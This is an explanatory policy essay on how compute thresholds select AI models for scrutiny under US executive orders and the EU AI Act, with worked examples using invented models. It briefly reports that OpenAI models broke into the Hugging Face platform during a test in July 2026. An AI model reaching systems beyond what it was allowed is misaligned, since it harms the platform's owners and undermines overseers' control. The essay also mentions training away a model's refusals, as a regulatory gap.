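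A high score on a good hacking test is better evidence of a threat to computer networks than the number of operations, so the new trigger could pick out a small model that a compute threshold would miss. If Model A proved very good at hacking, the NSA could designate it. But the order's tests are narrower than Biden's definition, since they cover neither biological weapons nor escape from human control. They would miss a Model C that excelled at biology but was very poor at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, towards security against threats such as cyberattacks. It adds that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

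Developers can no longer work out for themselves whether they are covered. In 2023, anyone planning Model C could use the usual formula to calculate from its parameters and training tokens that it would cross the threshold. The 2026 order does not define a covered frontier model, and the White House finished the voluntary framework that August without publishing it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the threshold was also classified, although the order uses that word only for the testing process.

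According to sources quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on August 4, the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either the capabilities or the risks. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. If that is right, Model A could be the best in the world at hacking and still fall outside the framework if its developer planned to release the weights, even though nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

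In September, another *Scoop* from Axios (2026) quoted a source who summed up the government's definition of a new frontier model as "you know what I mean". The framework was still unpublished by mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders could not tell, among other things, which models it covered.

Keeping test questions secret is easy to defend, because a developer who knows them can train a model to do well on them, or deliberately badly. The government can do this without hiding which models it wants to examine. A piece in Tech Policy Press suggested that officials keep their tests classified but add public screening criteria, based on either computation or capability, so that developers would know whether they were under review.

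Under the 2026 order, a model that crosses the NSA's capability threshold only becomes eligible for a review, which the developer may refuse. If the developer agrees and the review goes badly, the order doesn't require it to add any safeguard or reach any score. The order would therefore not be a safety standard even if the threshold were published and precise. Like the 10^26 threshold in Biden's order, the NSA's threshold is a trigger for scrutiny, but it is weaker because Biden's order required companies to report.

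Trump's order may have lacked the legal backing for anything stronger. An article in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing scheme without invoking an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress. The article says the order does not invoke one.

Yet the administration soon restricted models by other means. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount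 to a licensing regime that is voluntary "in name only". It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

If the critics are right about how the system works, officials are now deciding which models are fit to release, and they must have some idea of what is good enough. That idea could be a careful one, but the public has not seen any criterion that GPT-5.6 met when it went from restricted to cleared in twelve days. If a criterion exists, OpenAI's competitors cannot design their models to meet it until it is published, and Congress cannot judge whether it is too strict or too lax.

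## The presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 operations in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act demands more than Biden's executive order did. It requires developers of the most advanced models to reduce the risks those models pose, and it lets officials fine developers or make them withdraw a model from the market. Like the order, it identifies these developers mainly by training compute, although they can dispute the classification.

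The Act regulates "providers", meaning those who develop a model, or have one developed, and offer it in the EU under their own name. American and Chinese companies count if they offer their models there, even for free.

### From a count of operations to a legal duty

Three steps lead from training compute to the extra duties:

more than 10^25 operations → presumed "high-impact capabilities" → systemic risk → extra duties

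A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. According to *Article 51*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the EU AI Act, the Act presumes that such a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. It classifies any general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities as one "with systemic risk". Article 55 gives providers of these models additional duties.

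None of these steps requires anyone to test the model. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives the reasoning. Systemic risks come from particularly high capabilities, and training compute was "one of the relevant approximations" for capabilities when the Act entered into force. Under the recital, the threshold is an initial one that benchmarks should supplement.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This definition ranks models against each other rather than specifying what they can do, so the best model would meet it however weak it was. If every leading developer released a far better model tomorrow, today's best models would stop meeting the definition, even though their ability to hack would be unchanged. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose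 AI models* (2025) likewise state that the term does not refer to a fixed level. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that has a significant effect on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because it could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely through products built on the model. The definition does not specify how likely or how large the harm must be.

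### Notifying the Commission before training

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve chips long before they use them, so the guidelines expect a provider to estimate the total before the main pre-training run begins. In its notification, the provider states the estimate to two significant figures and explains its method. Model B's developer would report 3.6 × 10^25 operations and Model C's 1.2 × 10^26, probably months before either model was usable. Model A, at 63% of the threshold, needs no notification, but its developer must keep track of any later training that could push it over the threshold.

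This timing is close to what Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They suggested that a company give notice when it commits its resources to pre-training. They discuss checking the figures by comparing an estimate based on the hardware with one based on the model's size, by protecting whistleblowers, and by monitoring large computing clusters, which could also reveal undeclared training runs.

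The European Commission counts nearly all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities toward the threshold. This includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data (text that another model writes) that isn't publicly accessible. Computation used to generate such text counts even if the provider later discards the text.

Suppose that 1 trillion of Model A's 15 trillion training tokens are synthetic. Its developer used Model B to generate 10 trillion tokens and kept the best tenth. At two operations per token for each of Model B's 400 billion parameters, generating them took 8 × 10^24 operations. Adding the 6.3 × 10^24 used to train Model A gives 1.43 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. If the developer had to count only the operations used to generate the text it kept, the total would be about 7.1 × 10^24, which is below it.

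If Model A learns from Model B's answers, Model B's own training doesn't count towards Model A's compute total. Providers may also leave out safety testing, failed experiments that contributed only to their staff's knowledge, and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning.

The guidelines allow an estimate to be wrong by up to 30%, provided the company uses its best judgement and documents its assumptions. A developer could therefore honestly estimate 9 × 10^24 operations for a model that took 1.17 × 10^25. This allowance seems reasonable because companies must produce the figure in advance. But it makes it harder to tell whether models near the threshold exceed it, and those are the only models for which a precise count would matter.

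### Disputing the presumption

The presumption holds until the provider rebuts it. Under Article 52 of the Act, a provider can argue in its notification that its model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. The guidelines describe two ways to do this.

A provider can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced. It would submit test results, or forecasts if the model doesn't exist yet, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the model's design, its training data and the tools it will use. The Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so the case would be easier to make for Model B, at 3.6 times the threshold, than for Model C, at 12 times. The comparison is with the most advanced models at the time of notification, so Model B's chances would also depend on when its provider notified the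 Commission. The argument would have been hard to make in 2023, when few models were as large, but by late 2026 the provider could probably name many better models.

A provider can instead concede that its model is among the most advanced and argue that it still poses no systemic risk. This looks much harder, because the Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason. Even if Model C refuses every request for help with pathogens, it is still a model with systemic risk, and the refusals are one way its provider can meet the duty to reduce that risk. The Commission's position makes sense, because a provider that could escape the duties by describing its safeguards would not have to show that they work. For the same reason, a manufacturer can't exempt a gas tank from the pressure equipment directive by pointing to its thick steel. But the guidelines give no example of a successful argument that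 one of the most advanced models poses no systemic risk.

Submitting arguments doesn't suspend the extra duties. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change, and the Commission can still reimpose the duties later. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response.

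A provider that rebuts the presumption has shown that its model is less capable than the best models, which is little evidence that it is safe in absolute terms. As the best models improve, a provider could succeed with a model whose abilities would have caused widespread alarm two years earlier.

### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk when its training compute is below 10^25 operations, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. *Annex XIII*, as reproduced by the compliance firm Prighter, lists the criteria. The first are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute, which can be indicated by training time, cost or energy use. The others, as given by artificialintelligenceact.eu, are the model's types of input and output (such as biological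 sequences), its benchmark performance, its autonomy, the tools it can use, and how many people and businesses use it.

Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A fairly ordinary model in very wide use could therefore attract the European Commission's attention. In its answers to common questions about the Act, the Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

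If Model A proved exceptionally good at hacking, the Commission could designate it, whereas Biden's order would not have required a report on it. The provider would take on the extra duties as soon as it learned of the decision. After six months it could ask for a reassessment, but only with new reasons.

The annex doesn't assign weights to its criteria, so a company can't work out in advance whether the Commission will designate its model. This uncertainty is a drawback of rules flexible enough to catch unusual cases. It is a smaller problem than under Trump's 2026 order because the European criteria are public and the Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

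The Commission also has to find out about the model. On a strict reading of Article 51, a small model as capable as the best ones would be classified as having systemic risk without any designation. But under the guidelines, only compute triggers the duty to notify for now. Model A's developer could therefore have one of the most capable models in the world and not have to tell the Commission.

### General-purpose models and modified models

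The Act gives lighter duties to providers of general-purpose models without systemic risk. They must document the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data, although some open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model depends on what the model can do, which would be tedious for every small company to check, so the guidelines use training compute as an indication here too. A model probably counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate text, speech, images from text or video from text.

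The Commission's working paper of April 2025 had suggested a threshold of 10^22 operations. According to the final guidelines, that figure reflected examples from universities and non-profit research groups, which the Commission decided didn't represent the models the Act should cover. The Act's preamble treats a model with a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general-purpose. By the usual formula, 10^23 operations would train a billion-parameter model on about 17 trillion tokens, and 10^22 on about 1.7 trillion.

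This threshold is only a guide. A speech transcription model trained with 10^24 operations is still not general-purpose, and a chess program is outside the criterion because it generates none of the listed types of content. A smaller model counts as general-purpose if it is competent at a wide range of tasks.

Many companies take someone else's model and train it further. Under the guidelines, they count as providers of a new model if the further training takes more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the extra duties. Assuming that the three invented models generate text, the thresholds would be as follows.

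| Model | Training compute | Above 10^23? | Presumed to have systemic risk? | Further training that creates a new provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.3 × 10^24 | yes | no | more than 2.1 × 10^24 |
| B | 3.6 × 10^25 | yes | yes | more than 1.2 × 10^25 |
| C | 1.2 × 10^26 | yes | yes | more than 4 × 10^25 |

The Commission set the threshold as a fraction so that companies adapting small models wouldn't be at a disadvantage. Training on the same amount of new text takes more operations for a larger model, and a relative threshold accounts for that.

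But companies often don't disclose training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's figure, and that model has systemic risk, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Training Model C on another 830 billion tokens would take about 5 × 10^24 operations, so a company that did this would become a provider only if it couldn't find out or estimate Model C's original training compute. The rule is stricter for companies that know less, which may encourage them to ask the original developer, though the developer doesn't have to answer.

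The European Commission says that few modifications reach a third of the original compute, and that the rule is mainly for the future. It expects a modification of that size to change a model's risks in ways the original provider could not reasonably foresee. A small modification could also do this. If Model B's provider released its parameters, someone could try to train away its refusals with a tiny fraction of 1.2 × 10^25 operations, and success would not make them a provider under this criterion. The guidelines require each case to be assessed individually, so the Commission has some room to depart from the one-third threshold.

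### Moving the threshold

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold, and to add benchmarks and other indicators, when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. It would do this by a delegated act, which the Commission adopts itself without the usual legislative process, but which the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block.

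The Act gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might call for changing the threshold. The two can call for opposite changes. If a new training method let developers match Model B with half the operations, 1.8 × 10^25, a threshold meant to catch models of that ability would have to fall by half. More efficient hardware lets companies perform more operations for the same money, so more of them can train models as large as Model B. A threshold meant to catch only the most advanced models would then have to rise.

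The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities supports the second aim, as do Erben and colleagues. They recommend using the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and advise against using it to track a particular level of capability, because improving algorithms make that increasingly difficult. They also propose regular reviews, without which growing budgets would push more ordinary models over 10^25 operations, much as inflation pushes ordinary banks over a fixed dollar threshold. Each provider could dispute the presumption, but the Commission would have to review every provider's arguments.

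A list of the top 10 to 20 models would suit a regulator with few staff, but it would leave out the twenty-first model even if that model could also help someone make a weapon. The recommendation is based on the assumption that the newest abilities, which nobody has examined yet, deserve the most attention. That is plausible for dangers that only the best models pose, but less so for dangers that models still pose after better ones have overtaken them. The Commission would have to rely on designation to cover those models once they dropped off the list.

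According to the study, training compute is the best available proxy that a regulator can measure before release, but its link with capability has weakened as developers have found other ways to improve their models, such as letting them reason for longer when they answer. Its experts also had little information about specialised reasoning models, because China's DeepSeek was the only company making them that had shared detailed information about its training methods or compute. They write that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

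The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 to simplify it, but Article 51 still sets the threshold at 10^25 operations. The Commission can change the number without amending the rest of the law, so lawmakers had no pressing need to change it themselves.

### What counts as safe enough

The provider of Model C, having crossed the threshold, comes under Article 55. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, it must:

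- evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including tests in which people try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with an adequate level of cybersecurity.

The duty to mitigate is the most important difference from Biden's order. If Model C's test results are alarming, its provider must reduce the risk as well as report them. But Article 55 doesn't limit how much risk may remain, so the provider could reduce a risk and still leave a substantial one. It also doesn't specify what test result would be too dangerous, whereas the pressure equipment directive specifies what stress would be too high.

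Even the standardised protocols were incomplete when the duties began. The Commission acknowledged in its guidelines that outside evaluators were still developing their field and might at first use inconsistent methods, and said it would take this into account in its enforcement.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains much of the missing detail. Independent experts drafted it with the Commission's support. Its Safety and Security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk. A provider that signs up to the chapter writes a safety framework describing how it will assess and limit severe risks. The provider must state in it, in advance, how it will decide whether each risk is acceptable, usually by defining levels of capability, such as how much a model could help a novice obtain a biological weapon. These levels must be measurable, and the provider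 must justify them and leave a safety margin. It may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

So the European rules do contain acceptance criteria, but each provider writes its own. Suppose Model C's testers find that it can coach a beginner through making a pathogen. One provider's framework might forbid release until the safeguards had withstood months of attack. Another's might allow the same model to be released after a few weeks of testing, on the grounds that the hardest steps happen in a laboratory. Both providers could have followed their frameworks exactly. The Commission could challenge the second provider's reasoning, but because the code sets no common figure, it would have to argue that the criterion was inadequate.

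Signing the code is legally voluntary. For signatories, the European Commission says it will focus on whether they follow the code, and it may take their commitments into account when setting fines. A provider that doesn't sign must show that it meets its duties in another way, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code's, and can expect more questions and more requests for access to its models. The code's approach to acceptable risk therefore probably influences providers that don't sign it, too.

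The Act treats the code as a temporary substitute for a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. A provider that complied with a harmonised standard would benefit from a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the law would presume it had met the duties the standard covered. The code does not offer this. The presumption of conformity is separate from the presumption about a model's capabilities, which triggers the duties. If the standards bodies miss the deadline or produce an inadequate standard, the Commission can adopt common specifications itself.

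No harmonised standard seems to exist yet for models with systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (December 2026), the lawyer Mätzler says that the Commission expects providers to sign the code or comply with its chapters in another way, and does not mention a standard as an option. Standards for the Act's separate rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, are late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, cites this delay as one reason why compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The EU postponed many of the high-risk rules to December 2027 and others to August 2028.

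The EU took a different course for the most advanced models, whose providers' duties began on schedule in August 2025 with a code of practice in place of a standard. Andrew Critch had argued that governments often can't demand a solution before the technique for it exists. The EU got around this problem by requiring companies to assess and reduce the risks from their models, while leaving most of the question of how much is enough until later.

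### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, test models, require a provider to reduce risks, and have a model restricted or recalled. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

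The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, is responsible for enforcement. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a short Commission note on what would change in August, the office describes technical discussions with providers as its first tool of choice and says it may use its formal powers where those discussions aren't sufficient. It adds that most of the relevant providers had signed the code.

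The AI Office began using its formal powers fairly soon. On August 24, according to Mätzler, it sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. The threshold determined which providers also received questions about Article 55, which covers models with systemic risk. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

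In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. By October, the Commission was facing criticism over the pace of enforcement and the resources it had committed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

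The Commission's public tone had hardened by then. On September 11 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was high time for providers to "get their house in order" and bring their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The article notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with specific incidents.

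Regnier didn't say what would make a case extreme, and the Act doesn't give a figure for it. If the Commission ever recalls a model, it will have to explain why that model's risks were too high, and other providers will study the explanation. It could be Europe's first official statement of what is not safe enough, though it would come after people had started using the model.

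## The case for compute as a first filter, premise by premise

Biden's executive order and the EU AI Act both used training compute to choose which developers to question, not to decide which models were safe. Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should use compute this way, as an "initial filter". Models above the threshold would get a closer look, and evaluations would then determine which safety measures their developers must take.

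Heim and Koessler argue that the easier a metric is to measure, the less a regulator can usually learn from it about danger. They would therefore use training compute, the crude metric, to trigger light, provisional duties such as notification and testing, and base burdensome or final duties on a better metric. A developer above the threshold might have to take some precautions at once, such as guarding the model's weights, but could drop them if the evaluations showed they were unnecessary. Most rules about AI wouldn't depend on compute at all, because a biased hiring program does harm regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

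The case rests on four premises:

1. Models with more training compute are usually more capable.
2. More capable models are usually more dangerous.
3. A developer knows a model's training compute before training ends, and others can check it.
4. Small developers can't afford enough compute to cross the threshold.

Heim and Koessler concede that compute is only a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. If each were 0.8, and nothing else connected the four quantities, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

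### Compute and capability

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known attack on this link in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her as saying that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing", which makes fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler reply that she neglects what thresholds are for. A filter doesn't have to mitigate risk, and it can tolerate some exceptions, but it is not much use if the dangerous models are regularly among them.

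Better software is the easiest part of the objection to quantify. Researchers keep finding training methods and data that produce the same capability with fewer operations. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls about three- or fourfold a year. At the threefold rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 3.7 × 10^24 in three years. By then, matching a model that just crosses the American threshold today would take an amount of compute well below the European threshold.

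The true rate may be much faster. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay from the research institute Epoch AI, gives a best guess of tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | 10^26 becomes, after one year | After three years | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5 × 10^25 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
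| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold (best guess) | 10^25 | 10^23 | 1 year |
| 50-fold | 2 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^20 | 7 months |

Neither the bottom row nor three years of tenfold progress is well supported. The essay calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", and the estimates it surveys range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Researchers often don't know a model's training compute, and few benchmarks last long enough to compare old models with new ones. The estimates also depend heavily on the method. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. It gets sixtyfold from a weighted average of the trends and about sixteenfold from their median.

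The Epoch essay also checks its best guess, tenfold progress a year, against GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were released almost six years apart. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which seems too much for two fairly similar designs. Better training data may explain a large part of the gain, and methods that help more at larger scales may explain another part. In one experiment, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If many improvements work this way, small training runs gain less from them than the averages suggest, and thresholds go out of date more slowly than the table implies.

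Heim and Koessler's answer is reasonable as long as everyone's methods improve together. The largest training run would still tend to produce the most capable model, so a filter aimed at the newest abilities would keep working. Mertens and colleagues' finding that compute explains most of performance at the frontier supports this. But companies' methods differ a good deal. According to Epoch AI, xAI's Grok 4 had the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that assessors did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

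A filter can still work if it misranks models that are all far above the threshold. Methods that let a very capable model stay below the threshold are a more serious problem. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch's essay gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier model, BERT, using 3% of the compute. Both are small by current standards, so the ratio may not hold for large models. If it did, a developer could nearly reproduce Model C, the invented model at 1.2 × 10^26 operations, with 3.6 × 10^24 operations.

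Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more computation when it runs. By the usual count of two operations per parameter per token, Model A performs 7 × 10^13 operations to write a 500-token answer. If it reasons for 50,000 tokens first, it performs about a hundred times as many and may solve problems it would otherwise get wrong. Its training compute is 6.3 × 10^24 operations in both cases. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that neither Biden's order nor the AI Act attaches any duty to this inference compute.

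Heim and Koessler foresaw some of this. They cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. That would make Model A equivalent to a model trained with 3.2 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26 operations, roughly the range from Model B to Model C. They suggest that regulators allow for future improvements by setting the threshold about ten times lower. They also expected that such methods would not let a model skip several generations of growth in compute. That looks less certain now, because a later Epoch analysis found that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks.

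### Two cases below the threshold

In early December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder and chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations each, and many took far less. These included models that advanced the frontier of capability. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, says these totals include post-training.

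This disclosure is strong evidence against using 10^26 operations as a filter for the most capable models. In 2024, Heim and Koessler described models trained with 10^26 to 10^27 operations as above the frontier of the time. Two years later, Anthropic had moved the frontier a long way with some models still below that range. The disclosure matters particularly for American law, where there is a dispute over lowering the threshold to 10^25.

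McCandlish's "most", however, allows for exceptions, which could be the models of greatest concern to regulators. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, noted that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest models, could still be above 10^26. The statement also gives no lower bound, so it doesn't show that any Claude model falls below the European threshold. A total for one training run may also leave out operations that the AI Act counts, such as those used to generate synthetic data.

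backslashN took the news as very bad for international agreements that would control AI by monitoring large computing clusters. Nesov thought it depended on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and newer methods are three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 to match it. Both of these numbers are guesses, but the reasoning is sound. A threshold can miss most new models and still catch the ones that matter.

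DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a better-documented case, because the company published the model's size and the amount of training data. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, this comes to

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

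DeepSeek's pre-training of V3 used a third of the European threshold of 10^25 operations and about a thirtieth of the American one. DeepSeek then trained V3 further to make R1, a reasoning model that seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months. R1 would have reached 10^25 only if the further training had used twice as many operations as the pre-training. Epoch thinks o1 was probably above that figure, though it can't estimate the total. If so, the European threshold separated two models of similar ability, and anyone could download the weights of the one below it.

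The European Commission could still designate a model like R1 under the AI Act's other criteria. But someone would first have to notice the model, which is what the filter was supposed to ensure.

### Capability and danger

A more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it. Heim and Koessler add that people use capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily, so more is at stake when such a model fails. They admit that capable models also tend to make fewer mistakes and can be harder to trick, which lowers the risk, and that nobody has the data to say which effect is larger.

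A model's danger also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well prepared everyone else is, and both can change while the model stays the same. A model that finds software flaws also helps the people who fix them.

Some dangerous abilities are too narrow for a measure of general capability to detect. ESM3, a model for designing proteins, took 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the European threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate it as a systemic-risk model, partly because of the unusual kind of data it takes in and produces. Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which would have covered ESM3 because its training used ten times that amount.

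Heim and Koessler are unsure whether setting lower thresholds for risky fields would work in biology. Specialised biological tools take about one-hundredth as much compute as general-purpose models, so many developers could cross a threshold low enough to be useful. Data quality also matters much more for these tools, and there is little research on whether they improve predictably with compute.

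Capability doesn't have to predict danger precisely for the filter to work, but the models people can train below the threshold must remain non-dangerous. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists this as one of two conditions for an effective threshold; the other is that advanced models still require large, monitored clusters. Better software makes the first condition harder to meet every year. Suppose the ability to coach a beginner through making a pathogen first appears in Model C, at 1.2 × 10^26 operations. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, someone could train an equally able model below 10^26 within a month, and below 10^25 after 13 months. If it falls threefold a year, those periods would be two months and 27 months.

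A regulator could use that time to learn from Model C which abilities to worry about. Heim and Koessler think society might also use it to adapt, for instance by improving its defences, in which case the threshold wouldn't have to fall as fast as the compute does. This is plausible for software, where developers can fix a flaw once they know about it, but less so for pathogens, because a year is not long to develop and distribute a vaccine.

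### Knowing the total in advance

Evaluators can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, but its developer can estimate the training compute in advance. The developer has a strong commercial reason to get the estimate right, because it has to pay for the chips. A regulator can therefore use the estimate to ask for precautions from the start of training, such as better protection against theft.

After training, the developer can work out the total from its hardware. *Thomson* (2026), a paper about a family of models of that name, does this with the method in the Commission's guidelines: the number of chips, times the seconds they ran, times the operations per second each could perform at its peak, times the fraction of that peak they achieved. One trial with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips works out as

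8 × 900 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.30 ≈ 4.9 × 10^18 operations.

Training the largest Thomson model took about 4.6 × 10^23 operations. Even if the chips had run at their peak the whole time, the total would be 7.1 × 10^23, about one-fourteenth of the European threshold. A developer in that position can be sure without an exact count that its model is below the threshold.

Total training compute is harder to estimate for a developer near the threshold, especially the part used after pre-training. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added little compute. That reason has weakened since companies such as OpenAI began to use much more compute for post-training. A developer might also extend reinforcement learning for as long as the model keeps improving, which makes a forecast less reliable. Outsiders can't tell how much compute post-training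 now uses, and in its essay Epoch found too little public data to work out a trend.

Both thresholds also count operations on 8-bit numbers the same as operations on 16-bit numbers, which are more precise. Chips can generally work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so two developers who use the same chips for the same number of days could report totals that differ by a factor of two. Nesov had guessed that some of Anthropic's Opus models took 3 × 10^26 operations on 8-bit numbers. After McCandlish's statement, he concluded, among other things, that the company had probably used 16-bit numbers.

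Heim and Koessler also value compute because outsiders can verify it. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer used, and for how long, without learning anything about the model's design. This works less well when the developer owns its data centres, since the regulator has to rely on the developer's records or inspect the site.

Estimates of training compute are poor when developers publish too little. In these cases, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Training Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would wrongly place the model above the European threshold. A regulator who wants to use compute as a filter therefore needs a legal right to the developer's figures. Developers can also try to stay below a threshold,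 though Heim and Koessler expect this to be difficult because less compute usually means a weaker model.

### Small developers and the number of models

Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a training run would cost about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. These optimistic figures leave out staff and failed experiments. Few start-ups or universities could pay even the smaller sum. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes the cost of training its main argument for thresholds. It argues that measuring danger directly, as some critics want, would require expensive tests of every new model. The tests would be affordable for large companies but not for many start-ups, and most would be run on models that nobody had reason to suspect.

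The protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the performance of AI chips per dollar doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $7 million training run of 2024 would cost $1.75 million by about the end of 2028. Large companies also keep training more models above any fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models would exceed each threshold. The brackets here show 90% intervals.

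| By the end of | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

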